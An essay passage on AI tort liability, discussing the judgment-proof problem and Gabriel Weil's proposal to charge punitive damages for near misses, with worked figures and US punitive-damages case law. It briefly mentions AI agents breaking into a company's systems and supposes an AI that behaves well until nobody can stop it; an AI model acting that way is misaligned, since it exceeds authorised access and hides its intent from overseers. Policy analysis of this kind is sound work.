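The largest developers are now worth far more than \$10 billion. OpenAI is valued at \$850 billion, so its expected payment would be \$8.5 billion, most of the expected harm, if it kept that value after a disaster. But much of the value rests on investors' hopes for future products and could disappear after a disaster, leaving less money for the victims. If the disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a claim. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but insurers have limits too, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus.

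The judgment-proof problem is a strong argument against relying on liability alone. But judges and officials may not be able to tell which models are dangerous, and an order against a harmless model would have real drawbacks.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to keep liability while reducing this problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggests that when an AI system causes a smaller injury that the company can pay for, the court should add punitive damages if the incident reveals a risk of uninsurable harm. Punitive damages are an extra sum usually meant to punish especially bad conduct, but Weil would use them to make the company pay in advance for a disaster too large for it to compensate.

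The \$10 billion company could pay for only 1% of its trillion-dollar disaster, which leaves \$990 billion unpaid. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of \$9.9 billion. If the same flaw can be expected to cause ten smaller accidents first, a simple version of the proposal would add

$$\frac{\$9.9\text{ billion}}{10} = \$990\text{ million}$$

to the damages in each case. The company would then have a good reason to buy the \$1 billion precaution.

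American law makes awards of this size difficult. If each small accident did \$1 million of harm, the punitive damages would be 990 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It had upheld an award 526 times the actual loss in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on such people. States also usually require malice or something close to it for punitive damages, so Weil would need judges or legislators to relax that rule.

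Weil's proposal also brings back some of the guesswork that liability was supposed to avoid. A jury would have to estimate the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster, and a tenfold error would change the award tenfold. The jury would have better evidence than was available before any accident, because it could examine a real failure. But a company might respond by fixing the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil recognises this problem and would set higher punitive damages where preventing the small harm would do more to prevent the large one.

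This approach still requires someone to be hurt first, because punitive damages are added to an ordinary claim, and a person who has suffered only a risk has no such claim. The company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 might have a suitable claim, if it could show both a loss and a link to a much larger danger. A developer that expects such claims has a reason to be careful before any accident happens, but only if it thinks small accidents are likely to come before a disaster. If there were only a 10% chance of one small accident before the disaster, the punitive damages would have to be \$99 billion, almost ten times what the developer is worth, so it could not pay them. An AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it might cause no small accidents.
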